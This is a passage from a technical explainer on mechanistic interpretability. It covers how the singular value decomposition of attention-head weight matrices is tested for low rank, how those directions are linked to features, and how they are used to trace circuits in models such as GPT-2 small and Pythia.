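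When several heads share one W_K, the same argument applies to their QK matrices stacked vertically. Weight decay then favours a small set of key directions for the whole group. If every head in the group scores keys along one direction, sharing W_K may have contributed.

### Learning one direction at a time

Even without weight decay, a matrix built from two factors tends to learn its strongest direction first. Take the loss ½‖W_QK − T‖² again, and suppose both factors start very small, equal in size and aligned with T's singular directions. If T has strength s along one of these directions, the product's strength σ there grows according to

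dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

A small σ grows exponentially at rate 2s, so it takes a time of about ln(s/σ₀)/(2s) to reach half its final value, where σ₀ is the starting value. A direction half as strong takes almost twice as long. For target strengths 10, 5 and 1 and σ₀ = 10⁻⁶, the singular values develop as follows:

| Time | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 0.00001 | above 0.999 |
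| 3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.0004 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.79 |

At time 1.2 the matrix looks almost exactly rank one, but only because the other directions have not been learned yet. At time 3 it looks almost exactly rank two, and the remaining error is small enough that someone watching the loss might reasonably stop there. Smaller initial weights lengthen the time between learning one direction and the next, which fits the earlier observation that transformers with small initial weights develop more pronounced low-rank structure.

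*Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of staged learning in transformers. It proves that, with diagonal weight matrices and very small initial weights, the difference between the trained and initial weights gains rank in stages, by at most one at a time. Its experiments show that similar stages can occur without these assumptions.

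Their result concerns the change in the weights, not the weights themselves. With initial weights of ordinary size, a trained matrix also contains whatever remains of its random starting values, which can hide a rank-one change. A researcher with access to the initial checkpoint can look for such a change directly by computing

W_Q(t)ᵀ W_K(t) − W_Q(0)ᵀ W_K(0)

This is the difference between two matrices of rank up to d_head, so its rank can reach 2 d_head, or 128 in GPT-2 small. The random baseline also needs to be a difference of two such matrices.

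*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses how an attention layer learns in a linearised transformer with small initial weights, and divides training into two stages. In the first, the query and key matrices hardly change, while the others grow and align with a direction determined by the task. In the second, the query and key matrices change too, and the analysis shows the matrices approaching low rank once their overall size is factored out. This "rank collapse" happens in the weights, unlike the collapse of token representations described at the start.

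The QK matrix starts learning later than the OV matrix because its gradients are smaller at first. If all weights have a small size ε, the gradient for W_V contains one other weight matrix, W_O, and has size about ε. The gradient for W_Q contains three, W_K, W_O and W_V, and has size about ε³. W_O and W_V appear in it because a change in attention affects the head's output only through them. If training stops early, the QK matrix could be simpler than the OV matrix just because it started learning later.

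### When the factorisation changes what a model learns

Low rank that comes from training can also help a model generalise. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained one-layer, single-head attention models on an artificial fact-recall task, where the models had to infer facts about some subjects from associations they had seen only for others. A model with separate output and value matrices solved the task, but one that stored the OV matrix as a single block of weights did not, even though both can represent the same OV matrices.

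The paper attributes the difference to gradient descent, which favours an OV matrix with a small nuclear norm when the matrix has two factors. A 2 × 2 example shows how this can produce an inference. Let the rows be two people and the columns "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Training provides three of the four entries, all equal to 1:

```
| 1  1 |
| 1  x |
```

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 2 and the matrix is rank one. At x = 0 it is √5 ≈ 2.24. Favoring a small nuclear norm therefore fills in the missing fact that the second person speaks French. The sum of squared entries is smallest at x = 0, so favoring small entries leaves the missing entry at 0.

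The inference is correct only if living in Paris and speaking French actually go together. The model would produce the same completion if the two had occurred together by accident. Huang and colleagues use this mechanism to explain both generalisation and hallucination. A rank-one OV matrix may thus reflect an association that the model extended from some subjects to others with only partial support from the training data.

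### Optimisers and the order of learning

The staged growth in the table assumes ordinary gradient descent. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, replaces each update with a matrix that has the same singular directions but nearly equal singular values, so strong and weak directions grow at about the same speed.

In an idealised version of the earlier example, each singular value of the two factors grows by one unit per unit of time until it reaches its target. The product's singular values at time t are then the smaller of t² and the target strength. At time 1 they are 1, 1 and 1, giving an energy share of 0.33. At time 2 they are 4, 4 and 1, giving 0.48. They reach 10, 5 and 1 at about time 3.2, giving the final share of 0.79. Stopping early therefore makes this matrix look further from rank one than it will become, whereas stopping early under gradient descent makes it look closer.

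The same reasoning applies across heads, because models usually store the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix. Under gradient descent, the heads that reduce the loss most tend to develop first. If the heads' gradients lie along different directions, Muon moves them at similar speeds, so the heads develop together. Real gradients overlap and contain noise, and Muon also amplifies weak directions that are mostly noise, so the two optimisers differ less clearly than in the example. Even so, the heads of two models compared at the same training step could differ in rank only because the models' optimisers learn directions in a different order.

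### Separating the task from the training

If a researcher can retrain the model, a good first test is to train it with no weight decay, the usual amount and several times that amount. If the energy share stays high without weight decay, decay did not cause it. A lower share is harder to interpret, because weight decay also removes random starting values in directions the task never uses. Without decay, those values stay in the matrix and lower the share even if the head uses only one direction.

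The rank-one replacement test can distinguish these cases. If replacing the QK matrix with its leading term barely raises the loss in the run without decay, the extra directions were mostly leftovers. If the replacement raises the loss substantially in that run but barely in the run with decay, then decay removed directions the head would otherwise have used. Comparing the two runs' losses before any replacement shows whether removing those directions made the model worse.

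Plotting the top few singular values at each checkpoint helps show whether a head looks rank one only because training ended too early. If σ₂ is still rising at the end, the head may only be passing through a rank-one stage. A flat curve is less conclusive, because a weak direction can stay too small to see for a long time before it grows. In the gradient descent example, σ₃ reaches half its final value only at about time 7, long after σ₂ has levelled off. Most training schedules also lower the learning rate towards zero, which can freeze a matrix between stages. Continuing from the last checkpoint with a higher learning rate tests for this.

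Each setting needs several random seeds. Finding a rank-one head in every seed shows that the result is reproducible, but if all the seeds share the same weight decay and optimiser, it can't show whether the task or the training caused the low rank. Comparing settings helps answer that, and the variation across seeds shows how large a difference must be to count. Repeating the runs with Muon also helps test the role of the order of learning, since Muon makes an early rank-one stage much less likely.

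Changing the task while keeping the training the same also helps. In the model that finds the largest number, the same training produced a nearly rank-one QK matrix and an OV matrix with many directions, so it did not force every matrix to rank one. A more direct test would be to train the same kind of model to find the number closest to a target given by a special final token. For a target t and a number b, this task needs the score tb − b²/2 from the discussion of query biases, which requires a QK matrix of rank two. A large second singular value would show that the training allows a second direction when the task needs one.

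Retraining is rarely practical for large language models. Researchers can still compare a head with others in the same model, which were trained with the same optimiser and weight decay, and follow it through any public checkpoints. Without retraining, they can establish that a head is effectively rank one in that model, but usually not that its task required it to be rank one.

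## Deciding what the direction stands for

Once a QK matrix has passed the spectral and replacement tests, a researcher knows that the head ranks keys by one number, v·x. To say that the head "attends to names" is to claim further that this number is high for names and low for other tokens. The spectrum is not evidence for or against that claim, because multiplying W_QK on the right by a rotation can change the key direction without changing the singular values. A head that reads names can therefore have the same spectrum as one that reads an arbitrary mixture of properties.

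### Why a head's directions might be meaningful

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when a head's singular vectors match the model's features. A feature here is a direction that the model adds to a token's vector when the token has some property. Nobody knows the full set of features in a language model, so the researchers built a toy model whose features they could observe directly.

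The toy model has 20 features but only 10 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Each token has a random selection of features at random strengths, and its vector is the sum of those features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The model learns the directions as it is trained to recover the strengths from the vector. At the same time, a single attention head learns to reproduce a target attention pattern. In the simplest case, the target score is high only when the query token has one particular feature and the key token has another.

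After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. Its query direction u matched the query feature, and its key direction v matched the key feature. Both features had also become perpendicular to all the others. Without the attention head, the same 20 features formed ten pairs of opposite directions.

The match also held when 20 pairs out of 100 features mattered to the head. Each of the 40 features matched its own singular vector, and pairs with higher target scores had larger singular values. When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, the strongest pairs generally had separate singular vectors, and the weakest shared the vector with the smallest singular value. In this model, the leading direction is therefore the least likely to stand for several features at once.

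### The feature and the direction that detects it

A head's direction can differ from the feature it detects. Let the columns of X be the features that query tokens can have and the columns of Y those that key tokens can have, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. If the head should respond only to the pair x₁ and y₁, then by Theorem 1 of Franco and colleagues the trained matrix is

W_QK = α (Σ_X⁻¹ x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁)ᵀ

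for some positive number α. The matrix is rank one, but its key direction is proportional to Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁, the feature corrected for its overlap with the others. The two coincide if the features are spread evenly, because Σ_Y is then a multiple of the identity.

Here is an example with two key features of length one, "city" and "country", whose directions have a cosine of 0.6:

```
city    = (1, 0)          Σ_Y = | 1.36  0.48 |     Σ_Y⁻¹ city = (1, -0.75)
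country = (0.6, 0.8)            | 0.48  0.64 |
```

Scaled to length one, the head's direction is v = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from "city" and exactly perpendicular to "country". The table shows why a head that should attend only to cities needs this direction:

| Features of the token | Reading along "city" | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|
| City only | 1 | 0.8 |
| Country only | 0.6 | 0 |
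| Both | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If the head read along "city" itself, countries would score more than half as high as cities. The more the city and country features overlap, the larger the angle between "city" and the head's direction, v. If the two features had a cosine of 0.95, v would be about 72 degrees from "city", and a researcher who compared v with "city" might wrongly conclude that the head has little to do with cities.

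Multiplying v by Σ_Y undoes the correction and gives (0.8, 0), which points along "city". In the theorem's setting, every feature occurs independently and equally often, so Σ_Y is proportional to the covariance of the key vectors. A researcher can therefore estimate it from the head's inputs on a sample of text. The proportionality holds only approximately for real language, where some features are far more common than others and many occur together.

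Franco and colleagues define a "teacher" head that already has the corrected directions, and prove that a head trained to reproduce its attention must end up with the same matrix. If the two heads have equal attention, their scores differ only by a constant for each query, and because the tokens vary in every direction, only one matrix satisfies this. The proof therefore assumes the corrected directions as a description of what the head should compute. This assumption is sensible because, when there are more features than dimensions, these directions give the best least-squares approximation to a head that responds only to the chosen pair.

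### When features are unevenly spread

To see how unevenly real features are spread, Franco and colleagues used the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into many candidate features. Their measure is zero for evenly spread features and between 10 and 55 in the layers of GPT-2 small. At 10, the features' total squared length along the most crowded direction is 11 times the average.

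They then fixed the toy model's features, stretched them along a random direction to cover this range, and trained only the head. Even near the top of the range, the average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X, as in the city example, improved the match considerably.

A cosine of 0.75 is only modestly above chance for the toy head. The researchers took the best match among ten perpendicular singular vectors in ten dimensions, and a random direction would average about 0.61 on that measure. They also prove that the singular vectors stay close to the features when the unevenness is small, but the bound excludes nothing once the measure of unevenness exceeds about 0.11 on both sides, and every layer of GPT-2 small is far above that. For real models, the corrected direction is therefore the better candidate for the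 feature, and any claim of a match has to be based on measurements.

### Sparse attention decomposition

The measurement Franco and colleagues propose does not require knowing the features. They take the score of an attended key j, subtract the average score of the other keys, and call the result relative attention. The SVD splits it into one term per pair of singular vectors:

relative attention = Σ_k σ_k (u_k·x_i)(v_k·(x_j − x̄)) / √d_head

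where x̄ is the average vector of the other keys. If the singular vectors match features, and the two tokens contain only a few feature pairs that affect the head, then only a few terms should be large. The researchers call this sparse attention decomposition, a name from earlier work on tracing circuits, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024).

They tested the prediction on 12 heads of Pythia-160M, using one prompt in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. One to four of the 64 terms usually added up to the relative attention, and the number needed fell during training. In GPT-2, the number was also small in most cases over 128 prompts of the same kind, though it varied between heads.

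This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest positive terms can add up to more than the total, with negative terms cancelling the excess. For example, the terms 5, 4, −4 and −3 add up to 2, and the first term alone exceeds that, although all four are similar in size. If 64 independent random terms have a positive total, the largest three or so are typically enough to reach it.

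A separate, more convincing control uses a measure of sparsity that equals 1 when all terms have the same size and 1/64 when only one is nonzero. The average of this measure over the Pythia heads fell during training. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The sparsity must therefore depend on the directions the heads learned, and a few large singular values cannot explain it.

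This control cannot support a label for a head that is exactly rank one, because such a head and all its rotated copies have only one nonzero term, whatever the head's direction represents. The results make it more plausible in general that singular vectors match features, but they don't show whether a particular rank-one head reads a feature that can be named.

### Large contributions from small singular values

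In the Pythia heads, the largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. A small singular value can still give a large term if the readings are large, as in the earlier example of weighting by real inputs.

Suppose a head has two jobs, and each has to add 10 to the score before the division by √d_head. The features for the first job have length 1 in both the query and key vectors, so that job needs a singular value of 10. The features for the second have length 10 in both, so a singular value of 0.1 is enough, since 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10. The leading term then holds 99.99 per cent of the energy, but discarding the other term removes the second job.

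A high energy share in the raw matrix therefore does not justify discarding the remainder. Weighting the matrix by real inputs would give both jobs the same strength if they were equally common, and running the model with only the remainder would show that the remainder still does something. Without both tests, a researcher could label the leading direction correctly and still misdescribe the head.

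### When the leading direction is unstable

A label also needs a direction that stays put. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give an example in which a tiny change turns the leading direction by 45 degrees. With their ε set to 0.01, it is:

```
| 1.01  0    |     | -0.01  0.01 |     | 1     0.01 |
| 0     0.99 |  +  |  0.01  0.01 |  =  | 0.01  1    |
```

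The original matrix and the result both have singular values 1.01 and 0.99, but the leading direction has moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1)/√2. If the two coordinates stood for "city" and "country", its label would have changed from "city" to an equal mixture of both.

The general limit depends on the gap between the first two singular values. If E is the change to the matrix, ‖E‖ its largest singular value and θ the angle by which the leading direction turns, then

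sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂)

For a change with ‖E‖ = 0.2, the limits are:

| σ₁ | σ₂ | Largest possible turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 53° |
| 10 | 5 | 4.6° |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5° |

If the gap is no larger than 2‖E‖, the bound does not limit how far the direction can turn. The matrix change E can come from further training, from rounding the weights to save memory, or, for a weighted matrix, from using a different sample of text.

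If a head is effectively rank one, a small change to its matrix turns the leading singular direction only slightly. With an energy share of 0.9, σ₂ is at most a third of σ₁, so a change of 1 per cent of σ₁ turns that direction by less than 2 degrees. In heads with flatter spectra, a change of the same size can turn the singular vectors much further, which makes any labels researchers give them less reliable.

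The bound covers the worst case, and random changes usually turn the direction by less. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two with σ₁ = 200 and σ₂ = 192, and added 1 or −1 at random to every entry. The bound gives no limit here, but the sine of the angle was at most 0.2 with high probability.

If σ₁ and σ₂ are close but σ₃ is much smaller, the plane spanned by the first two directions is stable even though neither direction is. With singular values 10, 9.5 and 1 and the same change of 0.2, the plane can tilt by at most 2.7 degrees. The researcher should then describe the plane and avoid naming either direction.

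Comparing directions between two versions of a matrix also requires matching their signs. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, choose the sign that makes the dot product of the two vectors positive. For a head, flipping the sign of u or v requires flipping the other too.

### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

A common way to label a direction is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, cite Millidge and Black's (2022) finding that doing this with singular vectors often gives recognisable groups of words.

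Millidge and Black worked mainly with GPT-2 medium. In one late head, successive singular vectors of the OV matrix gave words about writing, recordings, journals and social media. In another, one end of a direction gave words about fire and the other end gave words about ice, so reading both ends is useful. Such themes were much rarer in early layers and absent from random matrices.

The leading vector was usually the least informative, which complicates a rank-one check. The tokens at its two ends were nearly always the most frequent and the least frequent. In a comment on the post, Brown described a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the leading direction was systematically harder to interpret. In one network, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. In Franco and colleagues' toy model, by contrast, the most important feature is on the leading vector.

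The leading direction may still have a very general function. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, measured how far each of 800 words shifts a model's answers to 150 questions away from the average answer. Rarer and more specific words shifted the answers more. These words also had larger readings along the read directions of OV matrices, which would make heads copy more from them. A direction that seems to represent a topic may partly track how rare or specific a word is, so anyone proposing a topic label should test it against word frequency.

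The method also worked much worse on QK matrices, which are more likely than OV matrices to be nearly rank one. Millidge and Black suggest that QK matrices deal more with syntax. An induction head, for instance, does the same job whatever the token is, so a list of words would reveal little about it.

One commenter on the post pointed out that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal, and that the published plot seemed to show most values near 10 or near 0. The reply was that the plot was misleading because it used a logarithmic scale and ran past the 64th value. A new plot of only the first 64 values showed them decaying roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours.

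That reply is only partly reassuring. If the values fall from 10 to 0.6 at a constant rate, each is about 4 per cent smaller than the one before. A change with ‖E‖ = 0.1 could turn the leading direction by up to 27 degrees and leave most of the others undetermined. The first few values fell faster than this, so the leading direction is probably more stable. At a constant rate, the leading term would hold only about 9 per cent of the energy, so this head is not a candidate for a rank-one description.

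Another commenter noted that the SVD of a table showing which words occur in which documents also gives readable themes. A readable list may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together, without showing what the head does with them. The remaining objection was that a model can store more features than it has dimensions, while the SVD returns at most as many directions as the matrix's rank. Millidge and Black agreed and suggested that a singular vector might represent a useful average of several related features.

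Manvi and Tajreen tested whether vocabulary lists predict what a write direction does. In Gemma-2-2B, they added a multiple of each direction to the output of an attention layer and compared the change in the logits with the vocabulary scores. The average rank correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.53 in the first six layers and from roughly 0.25 to 0.55 in the later layers, except the last, where it was about 0.75. The directions came from blocks of the layer's output matrix, so they are not quite the write directions of single heads. Even so, the vocabulary list predicts a direction's effect poorly in some early layers, probably because many later components process the direction before it reaches the output.

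### Checks for a named direction

The most direct way to test a label is to compute v·x for every token in a large, varied sample of text and look at the whole range of readings as well as the top. Suppose names make up 1 per cent of all tokens, but 90 per cent of the tokens in the top 0.1 per cent of readings. The label "names" looks right, but those top tokens include only 9 per cent of all names, and the other names may have readings no higher than those of ordinary words.

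It helps to write the label down and then test it on new text by asking someone who knows only the label to guess which of two tokens has the higher reading. Random guesses would be right half the time. The pairs should include cases that separate the label from other plausible labels, such as names in lower case, capitalised words that are not names, and rare words of other kinds. This step is easy for the models that find the largest number in a list, because there are only 64 possible tokens and a researcher can check them all.

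Raising a key's reading in a rank-one head changes the attention by exactly the amount the softmax formula predicts, so doing this confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence about the label. A better test is to change the property itself, for example by replacing "Paris" with "table" in the same sentence, and check that the reading falls. The researcher can also change the reading and check whether the model's predictions change as they would if the token had gained or lost the property.

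The choice of direction matters in that second kind of test. In the city example, v equals 1.25 times "city" minus 0.75 times "country", so adding v to the residual stream also removes some "country" from the token and affects every later component that reads "country". To test only the head's role, the researcher can change the input to that head's keys without changing the residual stream. To test whether the model represents cities along the proposed direction, it is better to add the feature estimate Σ_Y v. In both cases, repeating the test with random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

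The last check is whether the direction reappears in models trained from other random seeds. Franco and colleagues found good alignment across five seeds of their toy model, but their language-model results come from a single training run of each model. Comparing the vectors directly does not work. Each training run arranges its residual stream differently, so two heads that do the same job can have directions with a cosine near zero. The researcher should instead run both models on the same text and correlate the readings token by token, choosing signs that make the correlation positive.

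A high correlation between the two heads' readings shows that the direction does not depend on the seed. It does not confirm the label "names", because two heads that both track word frequency would correlate just as highly. If the correlation is low even though the top tokens in both models are names, the heads match only in their highest readings, and the label should apply only to those.

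## Describing a head that is not rank one

Most heads in language models will probably fail the rank-one check, since most published spectra are far from rank one. A head that fails may still have a simple description. The closest alternative to a rank-one account keeps several SVD terms and describes each one separately. Other methods learn their own rank-one pieces instead of using the SVD, and some of these pieces span several heads.

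### Several terms as separate channels

Much of this research uses the name-completion task mentioned earlier, called indirect object identification. For example, after reading that Mary and John went out together and that John then gave someone a drink, GPT-2 small has to supply "Mary". Earlier work found three groups of heads that work together in this task. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Inhibition heads use this information to change the query at the last position. Name-mover heads then attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output. Researchers label each head by layer and number, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

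In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried to find this cooperation in the weights alone. They first used the coupling coefficient C, which measures how well one head's output matches what a later head reads. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then split the earlier head's OV matrix into its SVD terms and scored each term separately, which gave much clearer results.

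A short calculation shows why splitting helps. Let σ_k u_k v_kᵀ be the terms of the earlier head's OV matrix, and let p_k be each term's share of the energy. If the output feeds the later head's queries, then

C² = Σ_k p_k C_k², with C_k = ‖W_QKᵀ u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖

The score of the whole matrix, C, averages over all its terms. If 64 terms have equal energy, and one scores 0.3 while the others each score 0.04, C is only 0.055, which makes the one strong connection hard to detect.

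In inhibition head 8.6, one term matched name mover 9.9 far better than the other 63 did, scoring five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant term, and duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. Merullo and colleagues found no such channel between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads.

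The strongest channels were often not the leading terms. In head 8.6, the channel was the term with the third-largest singular value, and in head 3.0, the two channels were the terms with the second- and third-largest. A rank-one approximation of either OV matrix would have deleted the part known to matter for this task.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the other name. Removing an inhibition head's best-matching term generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though it had little effect in head 7.3. These effects are modest, but each comes from removing one term in one of four inhibition heads.

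In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of a single channel's write direction, so the output no longer depended on the tokens the head attended to. Shifting the multiple one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and shifting it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second. This happened on 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with it second, so the number along this direction represents a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. Other directions and random heads had no such effect.

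### Choosing the terms from the input

Franco and Crovella use sparse attention decomposition to split an attention score into SVD terms. They object that Merullo and colleagues mostly use a score based on weights alone and choose the terms by hand. The formula for C_k supports the objection because it contains neither σ_k nor v_k. It measures how well a later head can read the term's output, but not how often or how strongly the earlier head writes it.

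Franco and Crovella instead choose the terms separately for every query and key. They compute each QK term's contribution to the score and discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. They then measure how much each earlier head wrote along the directions of the remaining terms, and keep the smallest group of heads that supplies at least 70 per cent of the total. Repeating this from each of those heads traces a circuit back through the model. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt.

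They applied it to 256 prompts, considering only cases where a head put more than half its attention on a single token other than the first. The number of terms varied with the head's job:

| Head | Job | QK terms used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attend to the previous token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Inhibition | About six |
| 9.9 | Copy a name | A larger set, but fairly consistent |
| 3.0 | Detect duplicate tokens | A broad range |

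The last row is expected, because matching tokens takes many dimensions. The first row is surprising. Franco and Crovella infer that detecting the previous token needs only a one-dimensional feature, but in a model without rotary encoding, a rank-one QK matrix can do this only if the key scores alternate between new highs and new lows. The method splits the raw score, so a likelier explanation is that the head's main term adds the same amount to every key, which has no effect on attention. Repeating the measurement on centred scores would settle this.

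After the researchers filtered the traced circuit to its most frequent connections, 52 per cent of its heads belonged to the circuit known from earlier work, and it contained 69 per cent of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may be genuine. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Removing the signal on a connection usually weakened the model's preference for the correct name, and doubling the signal usually strengthened it. These edits were very small, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the residual vectors before and after.

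### Learning which terms a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues let an optimiser choose the terms. They multiply every SVD term in the attention heads and feed-forward layers by a number m_k between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust the m_k to minimise

KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ_k m_k

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is small when the masked model's predictions match the original ones. The second part penalizes each term kept, so a term remains only if it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty.

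For the OV matrices and feed-forward layers, lowering m_k replaces part of a term with the corresponding part from a run on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different correct answer. This favours terms that carry the difference between the two prompts. If a head also moves information that both prompts share, the mask can drop the terms responsible for it without affecting the predictions.

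Sparse masks closely reproduced the model's original predictions on three tasks, including name completion and choosing between "he" and "she". Ahmad and colleagues report that name-mover heads contain several overlapping functions on different singular directions. In the pronoun task, some directions consistently push predictions towards "he" or "she", and scaling them controls which pronoun the model predicts.

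The number of surviving terms depends on λ and on the task, so it does not measure the head's effective rank. A large enough λ would leave any head with one term or none.

### One head, different inputs

A head with a single well-known function can still use different information on different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt using a method called ACC++. Each candidate signal is one earlier component's output along one singular direction of a head's QK matrix. The method estimates how much each signal raises the attention weight after softmax, then removes the strongest signals until the weight falls below a threshold. Because it works with attention weights, it ignores any term that raises every key's score equally.

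On the name task, this reduces the average number of connections in a circuit from 639 with the same group's previous method to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals use a single singular direction.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second, so testing only one word order would miss one of them. Head 9.9 copies the name in both groups, but the signals that determine its query are so different that their cosine similarity is negative. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last position, and head 9.9 matches the two. When the correct name comes first, this cue is unavailable, and head 9.9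 depends on more general signs of parallel structure.

Pythia-160M's circuits group more by the wording of the sentence than by the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits differ first by word order and then by language, though they share many components. How a head's function divides into terms can therefore depend on the model and the prompts.

A language model writes the descriptions, and another language model judges whether they fit. By this test, 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small have a meaningful description, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive. They also stop tracing their circuits at feed-forward layers, so they don't show what caused those layers to produce a signal.

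Cho and colleagues treat the singular vectors as gates that control what passes through a head. In layer 11, head 25 of Llama 3.2-1B, one QK pair connects words about festivals with months and seasonal events, and two OV directions concern Christmas and Halloween. The head can thus move information about Halloween to a later "pumpkin". Setting the QK pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention that makes this possible.

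Other singular vectors in the same head do something different, which the paper calls "position localization", so "Halloween head" would be a misleading name. Many of Cho and colleagues' automatic descriptions scored highly, but they warn against treating these scores as proof, because such tools also produce plausible descriptions of random features, so they rely on the ablation instead.

### What the SVD cannot separate

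All these methods take their directions from the SVD, which always makes them perpendicular. A head's jobs need not be. Suppose queries with feature x₁ should attend to keys along y₁, and queries with feature x₂ should attend to keys along y₂. If x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular but y₁ = (1, 0) and y₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then in coordinates along x₁ and x₂,

```
                             | 1    0   |
W_QK  =  x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ   =   | 0.6  0.8 |
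```

The SVD of this matrix has singular values 1.26 and 0.63, so the energy share is 0.80. The leading query direction is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the leading key direction points along y₁ + y₂. Neither is one of the head's two jobs:

| Query and key | Score from the full matrix | Score from the leading term |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and y₁ | 1 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and y₂ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| x₂ and y₁ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| x₂ and y₂ | 1 | 0.8 |

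The leading SVD term gives every pairing the same score, so it loses the head's distinction between them. The second term contains only that distinction. Someone who labelled the two terms might conclude that the head has one general job and one correction, when it has two equal jobs with overlapping keys.

The SVD also returns at most d_head terms. For example, a head with d_head = 2 could have the query-key matrix e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. This matrix is 1.5 times the identity on that plane. It gives a score of 1.5 to each matching pair and −0.75 to each mismatch, so the head can distinguish all three directions. But the SVD has only two terms, and because their singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the singular vectors.

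Franco and Crovella suggest that a feature may correspond to a combination of a few singular vectors, which would allow a head to recognise more than d_head features. This is a good defence of using the SVD to trace circuits, because a combination can still isolate the relevant part of an input, but it does not justify labelling each vector separately. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a singular vector may represent several features, and that a feature may need several vectors.

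### Training many rank-one heads

If the head itself is the wrong unit, a finer SVD will not help. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, hypothesise that one head can contain several "attention units" and that one unit can be spread over several heads. They call this attention superposition. Their method, Lorsa, trains a new attention layer with thousands of heads, each with an exactly rank-one OV matrix. With read direction v and write direction u, a head computes

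z_i = Σ_j A_ij (v·x_j)

and writes z_i u. At each position, only the K heads with the largest values of z_i contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between the new layer's output and the original layer's.

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 such heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 heads replace the original 32 in each layer, with 128 active at each position. The new layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals.

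He et al. would have preferred rank-one QK matrices too, but performance dropped substantially when they reduced the QK dimension. They kept the dimension at its original size of 64 or 128 and saved parameters by sharing each set of query and key weights among an equal number of heads. They suggest that the QK part of an attention unit may need several dimensions. But in trained models, QK matrices usually seem closer to rank one than OV matrices.

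He and colleagues describe a Lorsa head in Pythia-160M that predicts "you" after a word that preceded "you" earlier in the text, such as "thank" or "with". Its output needs only one direction, for "you", but its QK matrix has to match many possible preceding words. Two of the model's original heads share this function almost equally. They found that about 25 per cent of their Lorsa heads were spread over several original heads.

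A single behaviour can also require several units. When Llama-3.1-8B computes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads move information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Together they identify 36, although none does so alone.

The main criticism of Lorsa is that its replacement layer may produce the right output in a different way from the original. Franco, Rohr and colleagues list Lorsa among methods that learn from activations without using the model's parameters, and say that such methods can give unstable or non-unique results. A partial answer comes from He and colleagues, who show that Lorsa rediscovers known behaviours, including induction and copy suppression. Automatic descriptions of its heads also scored about as well as those of sparse autoencoder features, with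 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties in 24 comparisons. These results show that Lorsa's units are readable, but not that the original model uses the same units.

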